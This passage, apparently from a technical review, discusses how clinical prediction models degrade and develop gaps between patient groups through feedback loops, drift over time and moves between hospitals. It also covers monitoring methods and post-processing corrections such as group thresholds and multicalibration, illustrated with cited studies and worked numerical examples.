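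The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care stays from Boston, about 10% of which ended in death, and set the initial false positive rate at 20%. For each new batch of patients, it changed false positives into recorded deaths with a probability that represented clinicians' trust in the model, then updated the model and its threshold. With full trust, the true false positive rate kept rising, but the AUROC of a logistic regression model stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the decline. In a separate comparison of random forests, which combine many decision trees, a model that was never updated performed better than one updated on the corrupted records, but one updated on clean records performed best.

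How developers updated the model made a large difference. Refitting it on all data from the beginning limited the damage because the early records predate the model. Refitting it on only the past year of data was among the worst options, although earlier work had recommended this for handling a new record system. The model declined more slowly when users only partly trusted it. Reducing trust as the model's errors increased protected one type of model but not a random forest, because the random forest's rising threshold made it look better on the old data used to set the level of trust.

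*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined design choices. The threshold that maximised F1, a common summary of sensitivity and positive predictive value, gave a false positive rate of 19%, but a threshold with a rate of 9% led to better performance in later years. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated more than logistic regression because they could fit the false labels more closely. Having humans correct a random half of the errors worked better than a stricter threshold that let through the same number of errors.

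The most effective practical fix in both papers was a crude one, updating the model only on patients it had not flagged. More refined methods were poor at identifying the corrupted labels, and on a credit dataset none did better than chance. The 2022 paper leaves out events that correct predictions prevent, which it says need other methods. Its ranking of fixes may therefore not apply to the loop in the worked example.

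Both papers study a worst case in which every patient wrongly predicted to die does die. If 900 of 1,000 patients would otherwise survive, a model with a 20% false positive rate wrongly predicts that 180 of them will die. If all 180 then die, recorded mortality rises from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would surely notice. A smaller effect confined to one group could go unnoticed for longer, but none of these three simulation studies reports results by patient group. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes a related loop that doesn't involve a model. Doctors learn what a disease looks like from the cases they diagnose, so they keep missing the same kinds of patients.

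### Evidence from hospitals

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, although researchers had reported them in predictive policing. There is now good evidence for the early steps. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. Clinicians' responses also depended on their previous experience with its alerts, so the strength of a loop can change over time. Loops may often be weak, since clinicians acted on only about 15% of alerts in the New York primary-care data.

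Live data rarely show whether a feedback loop has caused a change in measured performance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the final year of that period, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall. This could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model was becoming miscalibrated, and the ratio alone can't distinguish between the two.

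A second Vanderbilt model, for suicidal thoughts and attempts, showed a far larger change, but for a more ordinary reason. In February 2021, the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader population, and the number of patients staff would have to screen to find one case jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136. In the original population, the number stayed at about 22. The Vanderbilt data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the rapid decline in the simulations. To test for it, a hospital would need to know what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

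### Repeated tests and late outcomes

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A plan that simply repeats the same fairness test every month is likely to produce false alarms. If the groups never differ and the tests are independent at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

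Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period and using part of that allowance at each look. They can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so detecting a large gap takes fewer recorded outcomes than it would in an audit of fixed size. For hospitals that monitor many groups and measures, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

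A test can use only outcomes that are already known. A hospital must wait 30 days to learn that a patient was not readmitted within that time, and some diagnoses require an expert to review the record. Dolin and colleagues propose combining sequential looks at the data with active labelling, in which reviewers label the cases likely to be most informative. They consider identifying which subgroups a decline has affected to be an open problem.

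### A monitoring procedure that allows for treatment

In the worked example, a hospital could recover the true risk from the flagged patients who were not treated. The event occurs in 40 of the 100 untreated flagged patients in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B, a rate of 40% in both. This works only if clinicians' treatment decisions were unrelated to risk among the flagged patients. If clinicians left only the patients who looked well untreated, the rate would be too low.

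Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, a team from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA, built a sequential test on this idea. It monitors how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the event. When clinicians begin to trust the model more, fewer high-risk patients go untreated, but the event rate at each level of predicted risk need not change. The procedure is a version of CUSUM, a cumulative-sum chart from industrial quality control:

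1. Collect outcomes for an initial set of untreated patients, from a period when the model's performance is stable. Use them to fit a curve that converts the model's prediction into an expected event rate. Choose how long to monitor and the total chance of a false alarm, such as 10%.
2. For each new untreated patient i, use the curve fitted to earlier patients to calculate the expected risk pᵢ. Record the outcome Yᵢ as 1 for an event and 0 for none, and compute (Yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ, where zᵢ contains a constant and the model's prediction. For the constant, an event in a patient with an expected risk of 20% adds 0.8, and no event subtracts 0.2. These values average zero while the curve holds.
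3. Add up the values from every possible starting point s to the present patient t, and keep the largest total:

   C(t) = max over s of ‖(Yₛ − pₛ)zₛ + … + (Yₜ − pₜ)zₜ‖.

The maximum is needed because nobody knows when a change began.
4. Simulate many alternative histories in which the same patients have random outcomes that follow the old curve. Set the alarm limit so that only the planned share of these histories crosses it at this step, then remove the histories that cross it. With 1,000 histories and a 10% allowance spread evenly over 500 patients, one history crosses for every five patients.
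5. If C(t) is above the limit, raise an alarm and investigate. Otherwise, refit the curve with the new patient included and continue.

The limit is valid if treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without treatment. It is also valid if they would have fared differently, as long as the difference stays constant over time and so cancels out when the procedure tests for a change. Both assumptions fail if a clinician starts to distrust the model and relies more on unrecorded signs. In the worst case that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated, this reduced the chance of detecting a real change by 30%. The procedure also assumes that outcomes are available immediately. False alarms exceed the planned rate when the initial set is small.

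Heavy reliance on a model can hide a decline in its performance. In one simulation, actual risk changed most for the patients with the highest predicted risk, and clinicians treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. The alarm came much later than when clinicians ignored the predictions, because few of the affected patients remained untreated. If the hospital in the worked example ran a separate chart for each group, flagged patients in group A would contribute evidence at a fifth of the rate of those in group B, because group A's clinicians follow the alerts more closely. The hospital would therefore notice a fault later in group A.

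Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also replayed 2,434 surgical records from UCSF to test the procedure on a model for nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%. The procedure raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Possible causes included new rules for anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, but the chart gave no way to distinguish between them.

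### Monitoring several groups at once

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a readmission model whose predictions influence who gets a follow-up appointment. One method tracks positive and negative predictive value in each patient group and gives more weight to patients whose treatment decision was unlikely. In the worked example, each untreated patient in group A would count ten times (1/0.1) and each one in group B twice (1/0.5), so that both samples represent all 1,000 flagged patients. The method fails if clinicians treat everyone in a group, which becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. It also requires a preliminary study of treatment decisions after launch, unless the hospital assigns treatment at random.

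In the simulations, risk rose suddenly after 500 patients, either for everyone or for a subgroup. A monitor that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when everyone's risk rose, partly because clinicians' use of the model had already lowered the apparent positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Whether monitoring each group separately was faster than monitoring the average depended on how widespread the decline in model performance was and whether the hospital had defined the right subgroup in advance.

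The method that most reliably detected a change checked for predictions that were too extreme in any group. It needs no weights, but its alarms are harder to interpret, and it may raise one because of a small group for which the model was never well calibrated. Randomly assigning treatment sped up detection in some cases and slowed it in others, which weakens the argument for withholding care from patients to improve monitoring.

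These tests compare each group's performance with a minimum level, not with another group's performance. A fairness gap could therefore grow without triggering an alarm if both groups stayed above their minimums. A hospital that wants to limit the gap has to set the minimums close together or monitor the difference directly.

### Comparing scores without outcomes

If outcomes are late or treatment has altered them, a hospital can compare groups by their scores alone. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) ranks each group's scores, divides them into equal shares, such as tenths, and calculates the difference between the two groups' average scores in each share. It alerts developers when a difference passes a preset limit and identifies the inputs that contribute most. It can do this as soon as the model has scored enough patients, and it does not depend on any single threshold for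 flagging them.

In the sepsis table, where scores are either 30% or 5%, this method finds a difference of 25 percentage points in the second-highest tenth and none elsewhere. The scores match the patients' actual risks, so a hospital that removed the difference would make correct scores wrong.

FairCanary can also miss a serious problem. If a new strain of infection doubled the risk of sepsis in group 2 without changing the model's inputs, the scores would stay the same and FairCanary would not raise an alert. In the worked example, flagged patients in both groups have the same score, so FairCanary would find no difference between them, although clinicians act on far fewer of the model's alerts in group B. Its developers demonstrated it on synthetic data, so it is unknown how often FairCanary's alerts would indicate real harm in a hospital.

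*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes Amazon's commercial monitoring service, which tracks bias measures on a model's live inputs and outputs and can add outcomes when they become available. With the outcomes in the worked example, the service would calculate a positive predictive value of 22% in group A and 30% in group B. To correct those figures, the hospital would also have to record which alerts its clinicians acted on.

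## Hospital records replayed: how gaps between groups move over time and between hospitals

To study how a fairness gap moves as hospitals change, researchers train a model on records from one period or one hospital, then freeze its parameters. They run it on records from later years or another hospital, compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, and calculate performance separately for each group. Because nobody saw the model's output while these patients were being treated, it cannot have changed their care or distorted their records through feedback. The model also stays the same, so any change in the gap beyond chance comes from the patients, their care or the way staff recorded it.

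Few researchers have repeated such a test often enough to see a trend. Roy and colleagues note that most audits examine a model at one point in time, and they call their own attempt to track the equalized-odds gap with a CUSUM chart an initial probe. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested an admission model on 77,481 cases from a later period, and AUROC was 0.81 both above and below age 65 and 0.82 in both sexes. These results suggest the gaps were small in that period, but a single later period can't show whether they are growing.

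### Ten years of operations on US veterans

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three random forest models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They based the inputs on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race or ethnicity. They then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, for Black and white patients and for women and men.

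Over that period, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. All three outcome rates were unusual in 2020, when the pandemic began.

Some gaps existed from the start. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's sensitivity was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, but its accuracy was 9 points higher for women. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the other 98%. Women had fewer complications, so at a shared threshold they presumably had fewer false alarms and more missed cases, like group 2 in the sepsis table. The accuracy gap between the sexes in this study is therefore mostly due to more false alarms among men.

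Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration got worse. Their monitor used a calibration curve, which gives the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk. The program kept adjusting the curve as outcomes came in, so that it described recent performance. A patient's calibration error was the distance between their prediction and the curve. A drift detector called Adwin (for "adaptive windowing") tracked these errors and raised an alarm only if they had grown. It also identified the recent patients who reflected the new pattern, and the model was updated on their records.

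The procedure then used a statistical test to choose the mildest adequate correction. It could leave the model unchanged, shift all the scores up or down together, shift them and also stretch or compress them, or adjust them along a flexible curve. None of these options altered the random forest itself. Over the ten years, the procedure updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Neither the alarm nor the choice of correction took account of race or sex, as is normal when hospitals maintain their models.

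### What happened to the gaps

Accuracy and calibration declined in all three frozen models, most of all in the readmission model. The gaps between groups followed no single pattern.

| Model and gap | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
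| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Held steady, and was larger than the frozen model's in later years |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Held steady | Held steady |

Whether the pneumonia model became fairer over time depends on the measure. Its predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates for men but not for women. Women appear to have started with slightly worse calibration, so the calibration gap narrowed only because the model got worse for men. A hospital that tracked only calibration would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer, even though the accuracy gap between the sexes grew over the same years.

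The updates improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, so the calibration gap that had been closing stayed open. The frozen model had a smaller gap, but its predictions were worse for both groups, and it's hard to see why a hospital should prefer it on grounds of fairness.

A correction for the whole population can also harm a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients with a predicted risk of 4% now have an observed rate of 3% if they are men and 4% if they are women, and that 91% of patients are men. The pooled rate is 3.1%, so the update changes everyone's score from 4% to 3.1%. The error for men falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the error for women rises from 0 to 0.9. Davis and colleagues suspect that the pneumonia updates helped men more than women because most patients in the data were men.

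The pneumonia model's accuracy gap between Black and white patients widened because accuracy fell faster for Black patients. Accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so the gap presumably closed and then opened in the other direction. Updating improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating somewhat reduced the model's accuracy gap by sex, but they found no sign of this in their statistical test (P = .73 to .75).

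Updating restored the readmission model's calibration and accuracy, but it also pushed sensitivity below its 2013 level, a drawback that the gaps between groups don't show. The frozen model's sensitivity rose over the years, probably because readmissions became rarer while its scores stayed high, so that it flagged more patients of every kind.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, though they used a stricter threshold of P < .01. They list nine measures of the starting gaps, which makes 54 possible trends across three models and two comparisons. Chance alone should produce fewer than one significant trend at that threshold, so the widening accuracy gaps are probably real.

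There is much less evidence on missed cases. About 3,700 women had surgery in an average quarter, and fewer than 90 of them would have developed pneumonia. With so few cases, a quarterly estimate of sensitivity can easily be off by ten percentage points. The share of women's pneumonias that the model missed could have changed gradually without being detected, even in a national database. Small numbers also kept Davis and colleagues from studying any racial groups except Black and white patients. The patients were also 91% male, and other hospitals treat a very different population.

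### From one hospital to another

Moving a model to another hospital can change the patients, equipment and recording habits all at once. The skin-condition model that Schrouff and colleagues tested in Colombia is only one example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether models that are fairer where developers trained them also tend to be fairer elsewhere.

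Researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They then tested the models on pooled X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the gap in underdiagnosis between patient groups. For three diseases, this was the gap in false negatives. For the label "no finding", it was the gap in false positives, because a false positive for that label is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy.

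In Boston, the gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points with ordinary training. False negative rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40, and some debiasing methods closed this gap while keeping AUROC about the same. But for the "no finding" label, the fairer models had larger calibration gaps between groups, as expected from the theorems.

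The models with the highest AUROC in Boston generally also had the highest AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the models' gaps in Boston and elsewhere correlated almost perfectly (0.98). For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one. In the other eight, a smaller gap in Boston was a reasonable guide to a smaller gap elsewhere. The race results outside Boston come from a single dataset, from California, because none of the other outside datasets recorded race.

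Yang and colleagues also measured how much each group contributed to a change in the gap. One model trained on the Californian X-rays wrongly called women and men healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. To repair the model, a developer would have to find out what is different about the images of women in Boston, and the Californian test results would have given no reason to look there.

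Research on newer models suggests that gaps by age recur most consistently. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on paired images and text. On three public datasets, they found gaps by age but more equal results by sex and race. All six models also did worse on collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The models partly recognise the treatment, so they would presumably do worse in a hospital that uses them before treatment begins. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate at which a model wrongly labelled patients healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. These studies measure gaps on several datasets but do not test whether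 a model's gap in one place predicts its gap in another, so they support only part of what Yang and colleagues found.

When a model moves to a new hospital, the group for which it worsens most need not be defined by race, sex or age. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups in which accuracy has dropped and for the variables that explain the drop. When the researchers moved a readmission model between hospitals, the most important of these variables was how often patients had visited an emergency department. In a second test, on health insurance in two US states, corrections that did not target the affected subgroup made the model worse for others.

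### Whether hiding a patient's group helps a model travel

A hospital that buys a model usually has only the developer's results to judge it by, so Yang and colleagues compared rules for picking a model from the Boston data alone. They scored each rule by the gap on outside data in 42 settings. Picking the model whose internal representation of the image contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method was DANN, which trains a second network to guess the patient's group from that representation and penalises the main model when the guess is correct.

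The reason for hiding a patient's group from a model is that the model may use signs of age or race as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut may fail elsewhere. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that hiding the group can help only if the data change between training and use. Hiding it has an effect only if an ordinary model would have used it, which means that it helped to predict the recorded diagnosis in the training data. Hiding it leaves predictions no worse only if it would not have helped in the data where the hospital uses the model. If the two datasets follow the same distribution, both conditions can't hold. A test on held-out records from the same hospital can therefore make the method look useless even if it would help elsewhere, and good results in one new place don't guarantee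 good results in the next.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, raise a more basic objection. If the representation contains no trace of the group, the model must flag the same share of every group. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the model flags 20% of each. It then misses at least 10 in every 100 people in the first group and wrongly flags at least 10 in every 100 in the second. In general, if the prevalences are π₀ and π₁ and the shares of wrong predictions are e₀ and e₁, then

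e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

On Dutch census data, hiding the group completely reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

Parikh and colleagues also tested a gentler version, which hides the group only among people with the same true outcome. This leads to equalized odds, which can still hold when prevalence changes, as in the pneumonia X-ray example. On the Dutch data, this version kept AUROC at 0.89 and the gap at 0.03. But on a US crime dataset, the gap was wider than with ordinary training, 0.28 against 0.20.

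These results seem to contradict the success of DANN, which tries to hide the group completely. Parikh and colleagues argue that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and that this failure probably explains the benefits reported in earlier studies. If so, DANN only mildly constrains the model, and a more thorough version would harm the model. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on the X-ray models that transferred best.

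As a compromise, *FairREAD* (2024) removes demographic information from the image representation, then adds the patient's recorded attributes back in a controlled way. After training on the Californian X-rays for two diagnoses, it was both more accurate and fairer on the Boston X-rays than the methods it was compared with. So debiasing during training can carry over to a new hospital, at least relative to the alternatives.

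### The best case for prevention

Two studies from 2025 are the strongest evidence that developers can reduce bias before launch. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) compared models that correct for race, ethnicity and gender separately with models that correct for combinations, such as Asian men or Black women. They used data from 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department in Boston and 22,222 to a children's one.

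They used two methods. Multicalibration adjusts the predictions for each group and band of predicted risk until their average is within a set distance of the observed rate, here one percentage point. The other method trains the model to do well overall while keeping the highest false negative rate of any group as low as possible.

At the adult hospital, the average calibration error across the combined groups was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 when the model corrected for each attribute separately, and 0.065 when it corrected for combinations. The average false negative rate fell from 14.2% to 13.2% with separate corrections and to 12.5% with corrections for combinations. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. At the children's hospital, calibration improved by a similar amount, the false negative rate fell less, and precision dropped somewhat at very high thresholds.

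These reductions in the groups' errors are a better aim than parity for its own sake, but they did little to change the differences between groups. With separate corrections, the adult model missed 21.8% of admissions among American Indian or Alaska Native men and 16.1% among white women. With combined corrections it missed 20.6% and 15.3%, so the gap shrank only from 5.7 points to 5.3. The recorded outcome, admission, is also a decision by clinicians. At the adult hospital, 39% of white patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. White patients may have been older or sicker, but a well-calibrated model will reproduce those rates whether or not they reflect need.

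The second study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* by Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, concerns the data that developers collect. It presents a measure called AEquity, which estimates from a small sample how hard it is for a model to learn about each group. A network compresses and reconstructs one group's records, and the measure comes from how quickly the network's errors shrink as the sample grows. The developer calculates AEquity for each group and for the groups combined, then collects equal numbers from each group unless the combined data are harder to learn from than the separate groups. In that case, the developer collects mainly from the group that is harder to learn about.

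In a test on chest X-rays, 1,024 images were enough to choose a strategy for a training set of 30,000. The AUROC gap between Black and white patients then fell by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For partial lung collapse, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 in white patients, which is what prevention should achieve. At the other end of the range, the gap for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) shrank by 29%, but AUROC fell by about four points in both groups.

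The gains were smaller with a larger and more accurate type of network. For four of the nine diagnoses, the mix of patients chosen using the measure was the original one, so nothing changed. For pneumonia, AUROC in Black patients rose from 0.77 to 0.78 with no loss for white patients, but for collapsed lung it fell slightly in both groups and a gap of 7 points remained. Gulamali and colleagues also took their "collected" data from existing public archives. A hospital that had to recruit the patients would face costs, and perhaps mistrust, that the test did not include.

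Neither study tested whether the improvement lasts. Lett and colleagues built a separate model for each hospital and randomly split its visits in half for training and testing. The adult records span 2011 to 2019, but a random split puts visits from every year into both halves. Gulamali and colleagues also tested on held-out samples of the same data. Both studies show that a developer can reduce a bias under the conditions of the training data. By Tseng and colleagues' argument, this does not establish that the reduction will persist with other patients, equipment or workflows.

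Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, came closer to such a test, with discouraging results. They gave more weight to under-represented racial groups and added information on missing entries to a model of hospital readmission in diabetes patients. The difference between groups in the share flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124, but the equalized-odds ratio, for which 1 is ideal, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. When they repeated the procedure with a new model on insurance claims, the difference in the share flagged rose from 0.693 to 0.730. They could not make a planned correction for changes over time because the public diabetes dataset does not give the year of each visit. Missing information like this in public data may be one reason tests over time are so rare.

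### What a frozen model leaves out

Replays measure a model's errors, but an error harms a patient only if it affects their care. The veterans' records show that the pneumonia model would have raised relatively more false alarms about men over time. We can't tell from these records whether surgeons would have treated those men needlessly, ignored the alarms, or begun to ignore alarms about women as well.

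Replayed updates also have an advantage over updates in a live hospital. Davis and colleagues recalibrated their models using the outcomes of patients whose care the models had not influenced. If surgeons had acted on the predictions, and done so more often for one group, the updates could have set off the feedback loop from the simulations and created a gap between groups that the replay could not produce.

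Running a frozen model on current patients without showing staff its output would at least show how well it performs on their data, and a trial in which staff see the output would show what they do with it. Such tests of bias correction are scarce. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models for prenatal scans. Of these, 27 had tested a model on data from an outside centre, where accuracy dropped by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven of the 78 had compared groups of mothers, and none had tested a correction for bias on new patients as they arrived.

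## Changing the output: group thresholds and recalibration tested on past patients

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, because the vendor keeps the parameters and the training data. But the hospital receives the model's scores and can decide which ones lead to an alert. Computer scientists call this kind of adjustment post-processing. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, point out that it needs no training data and works with any type of trained model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes it as often appropriate for vendor-supplied models.

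### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro, who defined equal opportunity and equalized odds, also showed how to achieve them with a model that is already trained. As Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, explain, the method adjusts the thresholds until the error rates no longer depend on the patient's group. For equal opportunity, a hospital could proceed like this:

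1. Choose a target sensitivity, such as the one the model already has in the best-served group.
2. Collect the scores and outcomes of past patients and divide them by group.
3. In each group, calculate the sensitivity at every possible threshold, and keep the highest threshold that reaches the target. A lower one would only add false alarms.
4. Apply the new thresholds to other patients, preferably more recent ones, and check the sensitivity, the false alarms and the number of alerts.

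Suppose that in group A, sick patients' scores average 0.60 and healthy patients' scores average 0.30, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.45 is one standard deviation from each average, so the model flags 84% of the sick patients and 16% of the healthy ones. In group B, the sick patients' scores are 0.075 lower, so sensitivity drops to 69%. Lowering the threshold to 0.375 for group B restores sensitivity to 84%.

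The new threshold's effect on the false positive rate depends on whether scores also fell among healthy patients in group B. If they fell by 0.075 as well, the false positive rate had dropped to 7%, and the new threshold returns it to 16%. If they did not fall, the model has become worse at telling sick from healthy in group B, and the new threshold raises the false positive rate from 16% to 31%. In that case, among 1,000 patients in group B, of whom 100 are sick, the hospital would find 15 more sick patients and raise 135 more false alarms.

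Equalized odds is harder to reach when only the sick patients' scores have fallen. No threshold for group B gives a sensitivity of 84% with a false positive rate of 16%, so the hospital can match both rates only by making the flags in group A less accurate. Hardt and colleagues' method does this with random decisions. With a threshold of 0.4125, group B has a sensitivity of 77% and a false positive rate of 23%. To give group A the same rates, the hospital would have to replace the model's answer with a coin toss for one in five of group A's patients, which would be hard to explain to them.

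### Reject option classification

Reject option classification changes only the decisions the model is least certain about, which are those for patients whose scores fall in a band around the threshold. In the usual version, the hospital flags every patient in the band from the worse-served group and none from the better-served group. It tries bands of different widths on past patients and keeps the one that leaves the smallest gap between the groups.

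In the example, the band that closes the gap in sensitivity runs from 0.4125 to 0.4875. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.4875 for group A and 0.4125 for group B, which gives both groups a sensitivity of 77%. For every 100 sick patients in each group, the model finds about eight more in group B and seven fewer in group A. A band that is symmetrical around the old threshold always lowers sensitivity in the better-served group. Setting each group's threshold separately can do the same, but doesn't have to.

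### Recalibration by group

Group recalibration is based on patients' risk rather than on error rates. The hospital adjusts each group's scores to match that group's observed outcome rates, then applies a single threshold to the corrected risks.

If 10% of each group is sick, a score of 0.45 in group A means a risk of 10%, because sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have that score. If only the sick patients' scores have fallen in group B, the same score there means a risk of 14%. With an alert threshold of 0.45 for both groups, a patient in group B therefore has to be at higher risk than a patient in group A to get an alert. Recalibrating the scores and flagging everyone whose risk is at least 10% removes this difference, and is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.4125 on group B's original scores.

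If the healthy patients' scores have fallen too, a group B patient with a score of 0.45 has a 23% risk. Recalibration then leads to a threshold of 0.375, which also equalises sensitivity. The two remedies therefore give the same threshold when all of a group's scores have fallen by the same amount. If the model has instead become less informative about that group, the thresholds differ, and a hospital has to choose between treating equal risks equally and equalising sensitivity.

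Results on real data are mixed. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a classifier for opioid misuse that missed more cases in some ethnic groups than in others. Its developers tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibration by racial group, but these only partly reduced the inequities in referrals for treatment and education.

*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* had more success, with a more modest goal. It chose a cutoff for each racial and ethnic group so that the number of patients flagged matched the number who had the disease. Before this, one model flagged 29% to 53% too many people, depending on the group, and another flagged 24% to 45% too few. Afterwards, the ratio of patients flagged to patients with the disease averaged 1 in every group. However, a model can flag the right number of people and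 still flag the wrong ones, so this ratio gives little information about missed cases.

Recalibration by group also relies on the recorded outcomes, which treatment may have altered if clinicians have been acting on the model's alerts.

### Multicalibration

Patients belong to several groups at once, and a score can be right on average for women and for older patients but wrong for older women. With multicalibration, which Lett and colleagues used for emergency admissions, the hospital lists the groups it cares about and corrects one group and band of scores at a time. Each correction changes the average scores of every overlapping group, so the hospital repeats the corrections until the differences between predicted and observed risk are all within a set tolerance.

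Suppose the model gives a 20% risk to equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. The true risk is 30% for older women and 20% for everyone else. If the hospital lists only "women" and "older patients" as groups, the procedure ends with scores of 26.7% for older women, 23.3% for younger women and older men, and 20% for younger men. Both listed groups now have the correct average of 25%, but the score for older women is still 3.3 points too low, and the scores for younger women and older men are now 3.3 points too high. To correct this, the hospital has to list older women as a separate group.

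Finer groups contain fewer patients. With 100 patients and a true rate of 20%, the observed rate can easily be off by eight percentage points, so a hospital that corrects every difference above one point would mostly be correcting noise. The hospital would need about 6,000 patients in each group and band to estimate a 20% rate to within one point.

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing racial and ethnic bias, all published by November 2022. Seven of the studies, including one by Barda and colleagues, calibrated a model's output. Across all the methods, 85% of the results were favourable. That figure probably overstates how well the methods work, because none of the studies tested its method in a real clinical setting and researchers who propose a correction generally choose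 the measure used to judge it.

### Two models in New York's public hospitals

The test closest to ordinary hospital practice comes from NYC Health + Hospitals, a safety-net system, meaning it treats many patients with little money or no insurance. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) examined two models in the system's electronic record, one that predicts acute visits for asthma and one that predicts unplanned readmissions. They compared each model's false negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The asthma model was most biased by race and ethnicity, and the readmission model by insurance, so they tried to correct those two biases.

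A method counted as successful if every group's gap in false negatives was under five percentage points, accuracy fell by less than 10%, and the alert rate changed by less than 20%. Separate thresholds met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not.

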